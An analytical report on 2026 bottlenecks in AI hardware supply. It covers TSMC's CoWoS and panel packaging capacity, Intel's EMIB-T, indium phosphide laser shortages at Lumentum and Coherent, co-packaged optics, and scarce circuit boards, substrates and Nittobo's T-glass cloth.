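TSMC publishes growth rates for packaging but not the number of wafers. Design & Reuse reported that TSMC expects the combined capacity of CoWoS and SoIC, a method of stacking dies, to grow by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027. In July TSMC set aside 10 to 20 per cent of its $60 billion to $64 billion capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. When an analyst asked how much was for packaging alone, Wei would not say. He explained that TSMC moves money to whichever machines are limiting output, and that testing equipment was also in short supply.

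The figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity come from outside estimates. 华尔街见闻 put it at about 10,000 wafers a month in 2022 and almost 70,000 in 2025, and expected 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese report, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Estimates for 2027 range from 170,000 to at least 200,000. The higher figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reported in July in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. These estimates are reasonably consistent with TSMC's growth rate of 80 per cent a year, which would take capacity from 10,000 in 2022 to about 190,000 in 2027.

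Few fabs grow nearly that fast. Packaging needs less investment than wafer production, and Chen put the wait for packaging machines at seven to nine months or more, compared with years for a new fab. Even so, TSMC was still dividing its orders among equipment makers in July, and its suppliers feared they would deliver late.

Forecasts differ on whether this growth will be enough. The bank UBS, as quoted by 华尔街见闻, expects demand for CoWoS wafers to rise from 1.31 million in 2026 to 2.48 million in 2027. It also expects industry capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a month at the end of 2027. If the industry adds that capacity steadily, it could process about 2.46 million wafers in 2027, nearly matching the demand UBS expects. Yet the same article cites an unnamed forecast that the industry will fall about 700,000 wafers short. Counting only TSMC's lines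 gives a gap of roughly this size, so the outlook depends heavily on how much of the work other companies can take.

### Broadcom's share of CoWoS

The table shows Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many CoWoS wafers each major customer needs, as 华尔街见闻 reported them. The report rounds Nvidia's 2027 figure to 1,200,000, but the article's total and other figures imply about 1,222,000.

| Customer | 2026, thousand wafers | Share | 2027, thousand wafers | Share |
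|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 56% | 1,222 | 46% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 18% |
| AMD, including Xilinx | 140 | 10% | 540 | 20% |
| Amazon, including its design partner Alchip | 88 | 6% | 126 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Marvell, GUC and Cisco | 36 | 3% | 130 | 5% |
| Total | 1,384 | 100% | 2,682 | 100% |

Broadcom is the second-largest customer in 2026. Morgan Stanley expects it to need 61 per cent more wafers in 2027 but to fall behind AMD. The article attributes Broadcom's demand mainly to network switches, which is odd, since most of the company's AI revenue comes from custom accelerators, though it also counts two versions of Google's TPU towards Broadcom's share. MediaTek handles another version, so Google's chips appear in two rows of the table.

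A company's share of packaging can differ widely from its share of N3 wafers. UBS estimated that Nvidia would account for 10 per cent of N3 demand in 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027. The 2026 share is low because most of Nvidia's accelerators that year are Blackwells, which need CoWoS but not N3 wafers. On the same estimates, Broadcom's share of N3 demand rises from 10 to 16 per cent while its share of CoWoS falls.

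These are estimates of what customers need, which is not always what TSMC has promised them. They also include work done by other companies, most clearly in AMD's growth. About 220,000 of the 400,000 wafers AMD adds in 2027 are for its Venice server processors, which mostly go to other packaging companies.

### Work that goes to outside packaging firms

Companies that package and test chips for others have existed for decades. The largest are ASE of Taiwan, which owns the packaging firm SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. They now offer processes similar to CoWoS. According to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), published on 23 November, TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full and TSMC was giving priority to AI accelerators, so makers of server processors were turning to these firms.

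Server processors are a sensible product to move first. Chips such as Venice use ordinary memory outside the package, so a failed package does not waste any HBM. Accelerators have mostly stayed with TSMC. Another November article, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), estimated that 26 million high-end cloud accelerators would ship in 2027 and that TSMC would package 85.8 per cent of them. That would leave about 3.7 million for other companies to package.

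The trade estimates for these firms are rough. 华尔街见闻 expected ASE and SPIL to go from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 50,000 a year later, and Amkor from 20,000 to 30,000. DIGITIMES, however, did not expect ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor until 2027. If the outside firms together have 50,000 at the end of 2026, UBS's total for the industry leaves TSMC with 110,000, fewer than in the other estimates.

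The distance between wafer plants and packaging plants also matters. TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but does not plan to open its own packaging plant there until 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

### Intel's EMIB-T and why Wei welcomed it

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), has no interposer. Like CoWoS-L, it uses small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds them in the package substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies. Only the bridges contain fine wiring, and the substrate carries the remaining connections. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridges so power can pass straight up through them to the dies, which suits accelerators because they draw a lot of power.

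An EMIB package has no interposer, so it does not need space on a round interposer wafer, but its substrate is harder to make. 华尔街见闻 claims, without giving a source, that EMIB uses a third to a fifth as much silicon as CoWoS and costs 30 to 50 per cent less per package. Focus Taiwan cited reports that EMIB-T has a yield of about 90 per cent. TSMC's 98 per cent yield is for a different product, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap of that size could cancel much of the saving because Intel or its customer would have to pay for the memory lost in failed packages.

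When an analyst asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei said he hoped Intel would succeed and take some of the load from TSMC, because most of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers. A customer that can get only enough CoWoS for a million accelerators has no reason to buy processor wafers for 1.2 million. If Intel can package the other 200,000, TSMC can sell the wafers for those too.

This works only if TSMC has wafers to sell, and N3 wafers were also short. Wei's answer therefore suggests that packaging was the tighter limit in July, at least for some customers. Later on the call he said of packaging that "the gap is bigger", but did not make clear whether he meant bigger than the gap for wafers or bigger than before.

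Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, raised the danger that customers who go to Intel for packaging may later buy its wafers too. Wei replied that packaging and wafers were different businesses, or else ASE would also compete with TSMC for wafers. But ASE does not make advanced processors, and Intel has fabs that need customers. Wei may be right about the next year or two, since moving a design to another foundry takes so long, but his comparison does not rule out TSMC losing wafer orders later. In October he sounded less relaxed about competition in general, saying that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

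How much work Intel will take is also uncertain. 华尔街见闻 reported that EMIB-T had won an order for Google's next TPU and that Nvidia planned to use EMIB for Feynman, a future accelerator. 黃 was more sceptical and argued that most announcements of a move away from TSMC were meant to show that customers were spreading their risk. In his view, testing a rival's process and moving production to it takes at least two to three years.

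### Panels instead of round wafers

TSMC's CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate") replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel to reduce wasted space. 黃 gives the first panel size as 310 by 310 millimetres, with later panels of 510 by 510 and 750 by 620. He expects packages to cover more than 80 per cent of a panel and costs to fall by about 10 per cent.

The benefit depends on how well the packages fit. The first panel has only 36 per cent more area than a wafer, but by the same geometry as before it would hold sixteen 5.5-reticle interposers instead of nine. They would cover 79 per cent of the panel, close to 黃's figure. The same panel would hold only four fourteen-reticle interposers, leaving half of it empty. A 510-millimetre panel would hold sixteen of that size and use 74 per cent of its area, so the largest packages gain most from panels that TSMC will introduce later.

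By June 2026 TSMC had begun testing a CoPoS production line and its machines, according to TechNews' *供應鏈已提供產品與耗材，台積電 CoPoS 先進封裝進入核心測試階段* (2026). A South Korean newspaper reported that TSMC could start mass production on panels as early as 2027, but people in the Taiwanese industry thought this was too early, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026). 华尔街见闻 expected large-scale production in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Wei said in July that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably CoPoS, needed about another year to mature before TSMC could use it in production with customers.

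Shilov (2026), in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*, reported that TSMC does not expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest AI processors. In October Wei presented CoPoS mainly as a way to control future costs. So for 2026 and most of 2027, any extra packaging capacity has to come from more CoWoS lines or from other companies.

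## Lasers for optical links

To train a large AI model, developers split the work among thousands of accelerators, which must combine their results before any can start the next step. Slow links would leave these expensive processors idle. Copper can carry signals fast enough only over short distances, because wires weaken signals more at higher frequencies. At 224 gigabits a second per lane (one signal path), a plain copper cable barely reaches a metre, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s silicon photonics capacity is the next AI bottleneck*, a blog post from July 2026. Even Broadcom's boosted cables reach only six metres. Light in a glass fibre loses less than a tenth of its power in a kilometre, but a fibre link needs lasers at both ends.

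### How lasers multiply with the size of a cluster

In a hypothetical network, each accelerator has one connection of 1.6 terabits a second, and each switch has 64 ports of that speed, as many as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can offer. All the accelerators must be able to send at full speed at the same time. Every link is optical, and each transceiver has eight lanes with one laser per lane.

A switch in the first layer uses half its ports for accelerators and half for switches in the second layer. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 64²/2 = 2,048 accelerators, and a third raises the limit to 64³/4 = 65,536. Each layer adds as many links as there are accelerators so that it doesn't slow the traffic.

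| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| Optical links | 4,096 | 196,608 |
| Transceivers | 8,192 | 393,216 |
| Lasers | 65,536 | 3,145,728 |
| Lasers per accelerator | 32 | 48 |

The larger cluster has 32 times as many accelerators but 48 times as many lasers.

Operators can reduce the number of lasers. If the accelerators sit close enough to their first switch to use copper, the larger cluster needs 2.1 million lasers instead of 3.1 million. Switches with more ports can make the third layer unnecessary, since two layers of 512-port switches could connect 131,072 accelerators. Some operators also install fewer links in the upper layers and accept slower traffic there. However, the example leaves out spares and the separate storage networks that many clusters have, which would add to the total.

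### Inside a transceiver

A 1.6-terabit module receives eight electrical signals of 200 gigabits a second from a switch or network card. The signals weaken and blur as they cross a circuit board, so the DSP first restores them. It then sends each one out as a series of voltages, each at one of four levels. Since each level stands for two bits, a 200-gigabit signal carries about 100 billion levels a second. A small amplifier, the driver, raises these voltages enough to operate a modulator.

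The laser supplies a steady beam, and the modulator dims it in step with the voltage, so four voltages become four levels of brightness. Lenses then direct the light into a fibre. The fibre that operators use for longer links has a light-carrying core only about nine micrometres across, so a small misalignment loses much of the beam.

In the module at the far end, a photodetector turns the light back into a weak current. An amplifier strengthens it, and that module's DSP works out which of the four levels each pulse represents and corrects errors. Every module sends and receives at once, so it contains both sets of parts. They are mounted on the small circuit board that Ramachandran said took six months to get.

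### EMLs, continuous-wave lasers and VCSELs

An electro-absorption modulated laser, or EML, combines a laser and a modulator on one chip of indium phosphide. The modulator is a strip of material that absorbs more light when the voltage across it rises. EMLs give a clean signal over several kilometres, but each lane needs its own, so a 1.6-terabit module with 200-gigabit lanes needs eight.

Makers also use indium phosphide for continuous-wave (CW) lasers, which emit a steady beam. A separate silicon chip splits the beam among several lanes and modulates each one. If one laser feeds four lanes, an eight-lane module needs two lasers instead of eight. Each laser has to be more powerful, because four lanes share its light and some is lost in the silicon. The silicon chip comes from an ordinary fab with large wafers, so this design gives module makers an alternative when EMLs run short, if they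 can get the CW lasers.

The shortest links can use vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs), which are made of gallium arsenide and emit light from the top of the chip instead of its edge. A VCSEL needs no modulator, because the driver varies the laser's current directly, and the maker can test thousands of them on the wafer before cutting it. VCSELs are cheap, but at these speeds their signals blur within about 100 metres.

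An all-silicon device cannot replace indium phosphide in the longer links. Silicon can guide, split and modulate light but cannot generate it, as 许 explains in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*, an article from the summer of 2026. When an electron in silicon drops to a lower energy, nearly all the energy it releases becomes heat, whereas in indium phosphide much of it becomes light. Makers grow thin layers of related alloys on the indium phosphide to set the wavelength, often at about 1,310 nanometres, where pulses spread very little in ordinary fibre.

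### Which lasers were short in 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from Lumentum, a Californian company that makes lasers and transceivers. In May, according to MarketBeat, its managers said that its laser chips were effectively sold out, that there was a gap of more than 30 per cent between demand and supply, and that they were allocating supply among customers. In July chief executive Michael Hurlston told a conference in Paris that the company was shipping over 30 per cent less than its customers needed, although it ran five indium phosphide fabs. The gap had grown since the previous quarter. A supplier shipping 30 per cent less than its customers need would have to raise output by about 43 per cent to meet demand.

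Lumentum's 30 per cent figure in May was for EMLs. 许 reported a warning from SemiAnalysis that CW lasers were also scarce, especially for optics mounted close to the processor, but gave no comparable figure. According to Converge Digest, Lumentum said the gap was even larger for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fibre routes between data centres. Pump lasers are not transceiver parts, so their shortage affects links between sites more than links inside a cluster. Hurlston and SemiAnalysis were both warning about indium phosphide, which VCSELs do not use.

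Hurlston also predicted that indium phosphide would become scarcer than memory. He sells the product, so his forecast deserves some caution, but his company's accounts support the claim that lasers were already hard to get. Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* reports that the company's gross margin rose from 37.8 to 50.4 per cent in the year to June 2026. Lumentum attributed the rise to fuller use of its factories, a better mix of sales and higher prices on some products. Customers with a choice of suppliers would have been less likely to pay those prices.

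Lumentum shipped more than twice as many EMLs in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, Semiconductor Today reported in May. Like the shortage at TSMC, the laser shortage came amid record output and even faster growth in orders.

### Why laser factories grow slowly

Indium phosphide is brittle, and large crystals of it are hard to grow without defects. Most of the industry still uses wafers 2 to 4 inches across, according to SemiAnalysis. A 300 mm silicon wafer has nine times the area of a 4-inch one, and many machines take about as long to process a small wafer as a large one.

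Lasers are tiny, though, so it is easy to exaggerate how many wafers they need. Hurlston said that telecoms companies buy lasers by the hundred while Nvidia and the big cloud companies want hundreds of millions, and that makers would have to go from thousands of wafers to millions. If each laser takes up half a square millimetre, a generous allowance for an EML, a 3-inch wafer has room for about 9,000. If only half of those work, 300 million lasers would need about 67,000 wafers, which is well short of millions but still a large increase for factories used to making thousands.

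Laser makers first have to buy blank wafers of indium phosphide. TechNews' *磷化銦大廠 AXT 與 Coherent 敲 3 年供應協議 盤後嗨* (2026) describes the American company AXT as the world's largest supplier of these wafers. AXT makes them through a subsidiary in Beijing, and China began requiring export licences for indium phosphide in February 2025. In July 2026 the subsidiary agreed to supply wafers for three years to Coherent, Lumentum's main rival. A laser factory outside China can therefore depend on Chinese export approval for its wafers.

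Next the maker grows the layers that emit light. A machine passes hot gases over the wafer, and atoms from the gases settle on it in crystal layers, some only a few nanometres thick. A slight error in thickness or composition changes the laser's wavelength. EMLs are harder to make than CW lasers because the laser and the modulator often need different layers. The maker grows one set, etches part of it away and grows the other beside it. A flaw at the join can ruin the chip.

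EMLs and CW lasers emit light from the edge of the chip, so the maker can't test them fully until it has split the wafer into narrow bars and coated the exposed faces. By then it has paid for nearly all the work. Next, it runs the chips hot for hours to find the ones that will fail early. A new design or production line must also pass a much longer test, typically 2,000 to 5,000 hours (about three to seven months) at high temperature, and more money does little to shorten it. Buyers insist on this test because a failed laser can interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of accelerators.

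These difficulties help explain why there are few large suppliers. James (2026) reported in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that Lumentum and Coherent together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity. Broadcom makes its own lasers, and so do several Japanese and Chinese companies. Ramachandran expected new entrants to help end the shortage, but Lumentum told analysts in August that it had not yet seen any real effect from Chinese indium phosphide fabs. According to StatementDog's record of that call, *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the company's explanation was that it has better technology and yields in EMLs and more powerful lasers. Lumentum would want investors to believe this, but it was still raising its prices during a shortage, when a new supplier should find it easiest to win orders.

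### How the laser makers responded

In September Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's chip business, told analysts that the company had that year increased capacity for EMLs, CW lasers and VCSELs and in its indium phosphide factories. He expected it to add significantly more over the next two years. CRN's account of the call has no figures for laser output. Broadcom planned to raise its capital expenditure from $532 million in one quarter to $1.4 billion in the next, partly to add capacity, but lasers were only one of the things it was expanding.

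In late 2025, Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, planned to double the company's indium phosphide capacity within 12 months by expanding in Texas and Sweden, according to Longport. *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had doubled its capacity and expected to more than double it again by the end of 2027, to over four times its late-2025 level.

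Coherent can move this fast partly because it has begun using 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area of the 3-inch wafers on its older line. Larger wafers often bring lower yields at first, but Anderson said the new line had started with higher yields than the old one. The company is also extending its 6-inch factory in Sherman, Texas. Semiconductor Today's *Coherent to receive $50m US CHIPS Act funding* reports that the work will double the production space there and quadruple the number of wafers it can make. The US government has offered up to $50 million towards it, far less than the $776 million that Coherent spent on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $104 million a year earlier. Coherent's operations used more cash than they brought in that quarter, so it is taking a financial risk by expanding in anticipation of future orders.

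Lumentum's plans for EMLs are more modest. It expected to make at least 50 per cent more of them in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their total data capacity should grow faster, because a larger share of them will carry 200 gigabits a second instead of 100. These faster EMLs made up about 5 per cent of units at the end of 2025, and Lumentum expected them to reach 25 per cent of its product mix by the end of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today. If that means a quarter of units, and the rest carry 100 gigabits a second, total capacity would rise by almost 80 per cent. Lumentum's next indium phosphide fab, in Greensboro, North Carolina, should open in early 2028.

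Customers have paid to secure this output. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of the two companies in March 2026, but its agreement with Coherent is not exclusive, and Ehsan says Nvidia can move orders from one to the other. Marvell, which competes with Broadcom in DSPs and custom accelerators, agreed in November to buy Lumentum. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* says the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028. The acquisition would not in itself increase the supply of lasers, but it would give Marvell both signal processors and lasers, which Broadcom already has. Other module makers might then have to buy their lasers from a competitor's parent company, although many already buy from a competitor, because Lumentum also makes transceivers and has begun putting its own CW lasers into them.

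Neither of the two big makers expected the shortage to end soon. Hurlston told Bloomberg in October that Lumentum had sold out through 2029 (Holloway, 2026, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*). Coherent saw no clear risk of oversupply until at least 2028, Caixin reported in November (*Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长*, 2026). Investors seemed less sure. Coherent's shares had fallen to less than half their highest price of the previous year, though the fall may have had more to do with the cost of its expansion, or with how high the price had been, than with demand for lasers.

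### Moving the optics next to the chip

In a conventional switch, transceivers plug into the front panel. Signals have to cross the circuit board to reach them, so each module needs a DSP, which uses a lot of power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) converts the signals to light inside the switch chip's own package, so the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance and the optics usually don't need a separate DSP. A related design, near-packaged optics, puts the optical parts on the board just outside the package. Either design could reduce demand for the DSPs that Ramachandran sells.

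In co-packaged optics (CPO), the laser usually stays outside the package because the switch chip's heat would shorten the laser's life, and because an operator can replace a failed laser in a plug-in module without discarding the switch. The external module sends steady light through a fibre to the package, where a silicon chip splits and modulates it. CPO therefore needs very powerful continuous-wave (CW) lasers.

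TSMC's manufacturing platform for these parts is COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). According to TrendForce's *Silicon Photonics Race Intensifies as TSMC Targets 2026 COUPE Production* (2026), it stacks an electronic die directly on top of a photonic die, which guides and modulates light. The short connection between the two saves energy. Borecraft says each optical engine will carry 1.6 terabits a second in each direction over eight lanes, as much as a whole plug-in module. Customers can design both dies and have TSMC build them. For customers without the expertise, the design companies Alchip and Ayar Labs have shown a ready-made version, Tom's Hardware reported.

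COUPE entered production in 2026, but volumes were probably still small in July. The technology site t.media reported that TSMC had begun production and that shipments would grow through the middle of the year, while Borecraft still described COUPE in a July post as "ramping toward volume production". In *TSMC pushes silicon photonics platform to mass production*, van Gerven (2026) expected full adoption to take many years. COUPE also adds to demand for advanced packaging because it uses the same family of stacking methods as some of TSMC's processors.

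Plug-in modules remain the normal choice for now. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) wrote in January in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that ready-to-use CPO products had arrived only in 2025. Operators know how to install plug-in modules, can buy them fairly cheaply, and can mix products from different makers because they follow common standards.

### Does co-packaging save lasers?

Nvidia says its co-packaged switches need a quarter as many lasers per port as equivalent plug-in modules. In the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators, five-sixths of the ports are on switches and the rest are on the accelerator side. If the switch ports used co-packaged optics with two lasers each, and the accelerator ports kept plug-in modules with eight EMLs each, the cluster would need about 1.2 million lasers instead of 3.1 million.

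Most of that saving comes from sharing each laser among several lanes, which plug-in modules with CW lasers can do too. If each module in the example already had two CW lasers, the cluster would need about 790,000 lasers with or without co-packaging. Nvidia's comparison is therefore a good guide for an operator replacing EMLs, but not for one that has already switched to CW lasers.

The number of lasers is also a poor measure of how much indium phosphide they use. A more powerful laser generally needs a larger chip, so fewer fit on a wafer, and the maker may have to reject more of them. If each usable high-power laser took four times as much wafer as an EML, a switch with a quarter as many lasers would save no indium phosphide. The makers do not publish the figures needed to determine whether such a switch saves any.

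In April, Wallstreetcn argued, contrary to Nvidia, that co-packaging makes demand for lasers grow exponentially. The article wrongly assumes that a conventional module contains one laser, when a fast module with EMLs has one for every lane. Its argument is stronger if co-packaging leads operators to install many more optical ports, as 许 expects. The largest version of Nvidia's switch has 512 ports of 800 gigabits a second.

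Optics could also replace copper inside the rack, where links use no lasers today. According to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*, Hurlston told analysts in August that near-packaged optics was entirely additional business for Lumentum, and that its largest CPO customer was considering the technology for new uses. If he is right, total demand for lasers will grow even if each port needs fewer of them, and more of that demand will be for high-power CW lasers, which are already difficult to make.

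This shift came too late to explain much of the shortage in 2026. Lumentum was already shipping some lasers for co-packaged optics, but it expected demand for them to rise sharply only in the second half of 2027, and its leading customer to install the technology on a large scale in 2028. Until then, operators will mostly buy plug-in modules, so the supply of EMLs and ordinary CW lasers will matter more to them.

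## Circuit boards and package substrates

Transceiver makers also need small circuit boards to hold the lasers and DSPs, and Ramachandran called the shortage of these boards unexpected. Package substrates, a related product that AI processors need, also ran short in 2026. Both products are made with woven glass, and one Japanese company makes most of the special cloth that advanced substrates require.

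### Making a circuit board

A laminate maker soaks glass cloth in liquid resin and partly hardens the resin to make a sheet called prepreg. It then presses prepreg between sheets of copper foil at high temperature until the resin sets. The glass strengthens the sheet, the resin insulates, and the copper later becomes the wiring.

The board maker buys these sheets and coats the copper with a light-sensitive film. It exposes the film to light in the pattern of the wiring, washes the film off wherever there should be no copper, and dissolves the bare copper in a chemical bath. It then stacks several of these sheets with fresh prepreg between them and presses the stack into one board. It drills holes through the board and plates their walls with copper so current can pass between layers. Finally, it patterns the outer layers, adds a protective coating and tests the connections.

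### What makes AI boards harder

The chemical bath dissolves the foil sideways as well as downwards. If the foil is 18 micrometres thick and the bath dissolves half as far sideways as down, a line loses 9 micrometres from each edge. That hardly matters to a line 100 micrometres wide, but a 30-micrometre line would lose 60 per cent of its width. Drawing the lines wider to compensate soon makes neighbouring lines touch.

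Makers of boards with fine lines therefore use the modified semi-additive process (mSAP), which builds up most of the copper instead of etching it away. They start with a copper layer a few micrometres thick, cover the areas that will become gaps between the lines with film, and plate more copper onto the rest. They then remove the film and briefly etch the thin layer out of the gaps. According to Wallstreetcn, boards for the fastest transceivers typically need mSAP and come mainly from companies that already make very dense boards or package substrates.

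Boards for AI servers are larger and need many layers to carry signals and power. A maker can inspect each layer before pressing, but misaligned layers and badly plated holes show up only afterwards, when one fault can ruin the whole board. As with the parts in a chip package, small risks multiply. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, only 74 per cent of thirty-layer boards will work. In the densest designs, the maker presses, drills and plates a few layers, adds more, and repeats the cycle. A board that needs four cycles takes up the presses and plating lines for about four times as long as a simple one, so a factory that switches to such boards makes fewer boards with the same machines.

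Fast signals also need better materials, because resin and glass turn part of a signal into heat. A standard approximation for this loss is:

loss in decibels per metre ≈ 91 × f × √Dk × Df

Here f is the frequency in gigahertz, Dk is the dielectric constant (a measure of how much the material slows the signal), and Df is the dissipation factor (a measure of how readily it absorbs energy). The signal in a 200-gigabit lane alternates at up to 50 gigahertz. In FR-4, the ordinary board material, Dk is about 4 and Df about 0.02, which gives a loss of 182 decibels per metre. After ten centimetres, 1.5 per cent of the signal's power would remain. With a Dk of 3 and a Df of 0.0015, typical of a very good laminate, 76 per cent would remain. Losses in the copper would reduce both figures further.

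A good laminate needs a special resin, smoother copper and glass cloth with a low dielectric constant. Fulltech, a Taiwanese maker of such cloth, told shareholders in June that AI servers and fast switches were raising both demand for board materials and the quality customers required (Wang, 2026, *Fulltech sees low DK2 shipments rising, starts M9 quartz cloth certification*, DIGITIMES). The company had also begun certifying quartz cloth. Data travels faster through quartz cloth than through ordinary glass cloth, but quartz is hard and difficult to process.

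### How six weeks became six months

A modest shortage can cause long waits. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 boards a month and normally delivers in six weeks. A new customer will wait six months once the queue has grown by four and a half months of work, or 450,000 boards. If customers order 130,000 boards a month, that takes 15 months. If they order 200,000, it takes four and a half months. In both cases the lead time quadruples although demand is at most twice supply, and the factory runs at full output throughout. Customers who order early because they expect a wait make the queue even longer.

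The immediate cause, according to Ramachandran, was that board makers in Taiwan and China were at full capacity. Wallstreetcn offered its own explanation for why they were slow to catch up. The mSAP process for transceiver boards overlaps with the one for package substrates, so transceivers and AI processors were competing for some of the same production capacity. The boards also need very low-loss materials and precise control of their electrical properties, which many ordinary board makers cannot manage. Both points are plausible, but the article names no board makers and gives no production figures.

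Materials were getting scarcer as well. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that orders from laminate makers had left the two largest suppliers of glass cloth, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, short of capacity. By August the problem had spread to ordinary materials. With glass cloth and copper foil both in short supply, Kingboard Laminates, a large Chinese producer, raised its prices by 10 per cent for FR-4 and 20 per cent for prepreg with thin cloth (Wang, 2026, *Kingboard Laminates raises prices again as CCL shortages deepen*).

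Before a module maker can use a new supplier's boards, it has to check that they carry signals cleanly and survive repeated heating and cooling, and its own customers may want to test the finished modules again. Wallstreetcn put this approval at more than six months, so a module maker that started looking for a second supplier in March would have received its boards no sooner than if it had waited for its first supplier.

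The low price of the board does not ease the shortage much either. If a $1,000 module contains a $20 board, a maker that is 1,000 boards short lacks only $20,000 worth of parts but cannot complete $1 million worth of modules. It would pay $60 a board, since that adds just 4 per cent to the price of the module. Every other module maker would do the same, so a higher price reduces demand by almost nothing. It can attract new factories, but those take time to build, and a board maker may hesitate to build an expensive line for a product that brings in so little per unit.

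### From board to package substrate

A package substrate does the same job as a circuit board on a much finer scale. Large processors use a type called the flip-chip ball grid array, or FC-BGA. The chip, or the interposer that carries several chips, sits face down on tiny solder bumps on top of the substrate, and larger solder balls underneath connect the substrate to the circuit board.

A substrate maker starts with a thick core of glass cloth and resin. It covers both faces with an insulating film, usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), drills tiny holes in the film with a laser, and plates fine copper lines onto it. It then repeats these steps to add more layers. The lines can be about 10 micrometres wide, several times finer than on a transceiver board, so a speck of dust can break one or join two.

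Braun explains in *Advanced Packaging* that processors with more dies and more connections need larger substrates with more wiring layers. This quickly uses up a factory's capacity. In the example that follows, a factory makes substrates on panels of 510 by 515 millimetres, faults occur at random at a rate of 0.003 per square centimetre, and any fault makes a substrate useless.

| | Small substrate | Large substrate | Large, with twice the layers |
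|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 55 mm | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Substrates per panel | 81 | 25 | 25 |
| Yield | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| Good substrates per panel | 74 | 19 | 14 |

The last column assumes that doubling the layers doubles the faults. Doubling the layers also means about twice as many trips through the plating lines. Because of the extra faults and plating trips, each good large substrate takes up roughly 11 times as much of the factory's plating time as a small one, although it has only 3.3 times the area. A substrate with a broken connection usually cannot be sold, whereas a die with a faulty block may still be.

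Substrate makers are preparing for such sizes. The Japanese company Toppan designed a new line at its Niigata plant for substrates too large for the industry's standard trays, according to WhatTheyThink's *Bolstering high-end substrate production capabilities to meet semiconductor needs*. Toppan also improved inspection and protection against stray particles to raise yields.

Some of the largest expansions depend on customers' money or will come too late for 2026. Ibiden, another Japanese maker, plans to spend about 500 billion yen between fiscal 2026 and 2028 and to start up the first new capacity in fiscal 2027 (Japan IR, *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates*, 2026). AT&S of Austria will invest up to 2 billion euros in Malaysia and says long-term customer commitments will finance the whole sum (Hsiao, *AT&S to invest up to EUR2 billion in Malaysia*,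 2026). These factories will need more glass cloth, which was already scarce, for the cores of their substrates.

### T-glass and Nittobo

Large substrates need special glass to limit how much they expand and shrink with temperature. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, while a substrate with ordinary glass in its core might expand by 15. When a package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate under a 69-millimetre interposer (the 5.5-reticle size) would shrink by about 166 micrometres more than the silicon, or 83 at each edge. This mismatch is a large part of the distance between neighbouring solder bumps, so the joints crack or the package bends. Cutting the substrate's expansion to 8 parts per million would reduce the mismatch at each edge to about 35 micrometres. The mismatch also grows in proportion to the package's width, so a design that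 is safe at one size may fail at a larger one.

T-glass is a glass cloth that reduces this expansion. TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) reports that T-glass expands by 2.8 parts per million and that Nittobo (Nitto Boseki) has about 90 per cent of the world market. Nittobo hopes to introduce a version that expands by only 2.0 parts per million as early as 2028. A glass that expands less than silicon is useful because the resin and copper around it expand far more.

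*〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* (小島, August 2026) reported that limited supplies of glass cloth were still slowing the growth of the whole substrate industry. Nittobo had earlier expanded to supply 5G mobile networks, but the expected demand did not arrive. Although AI demand later took up the capacity, that experience gives the company reason to build in stages.

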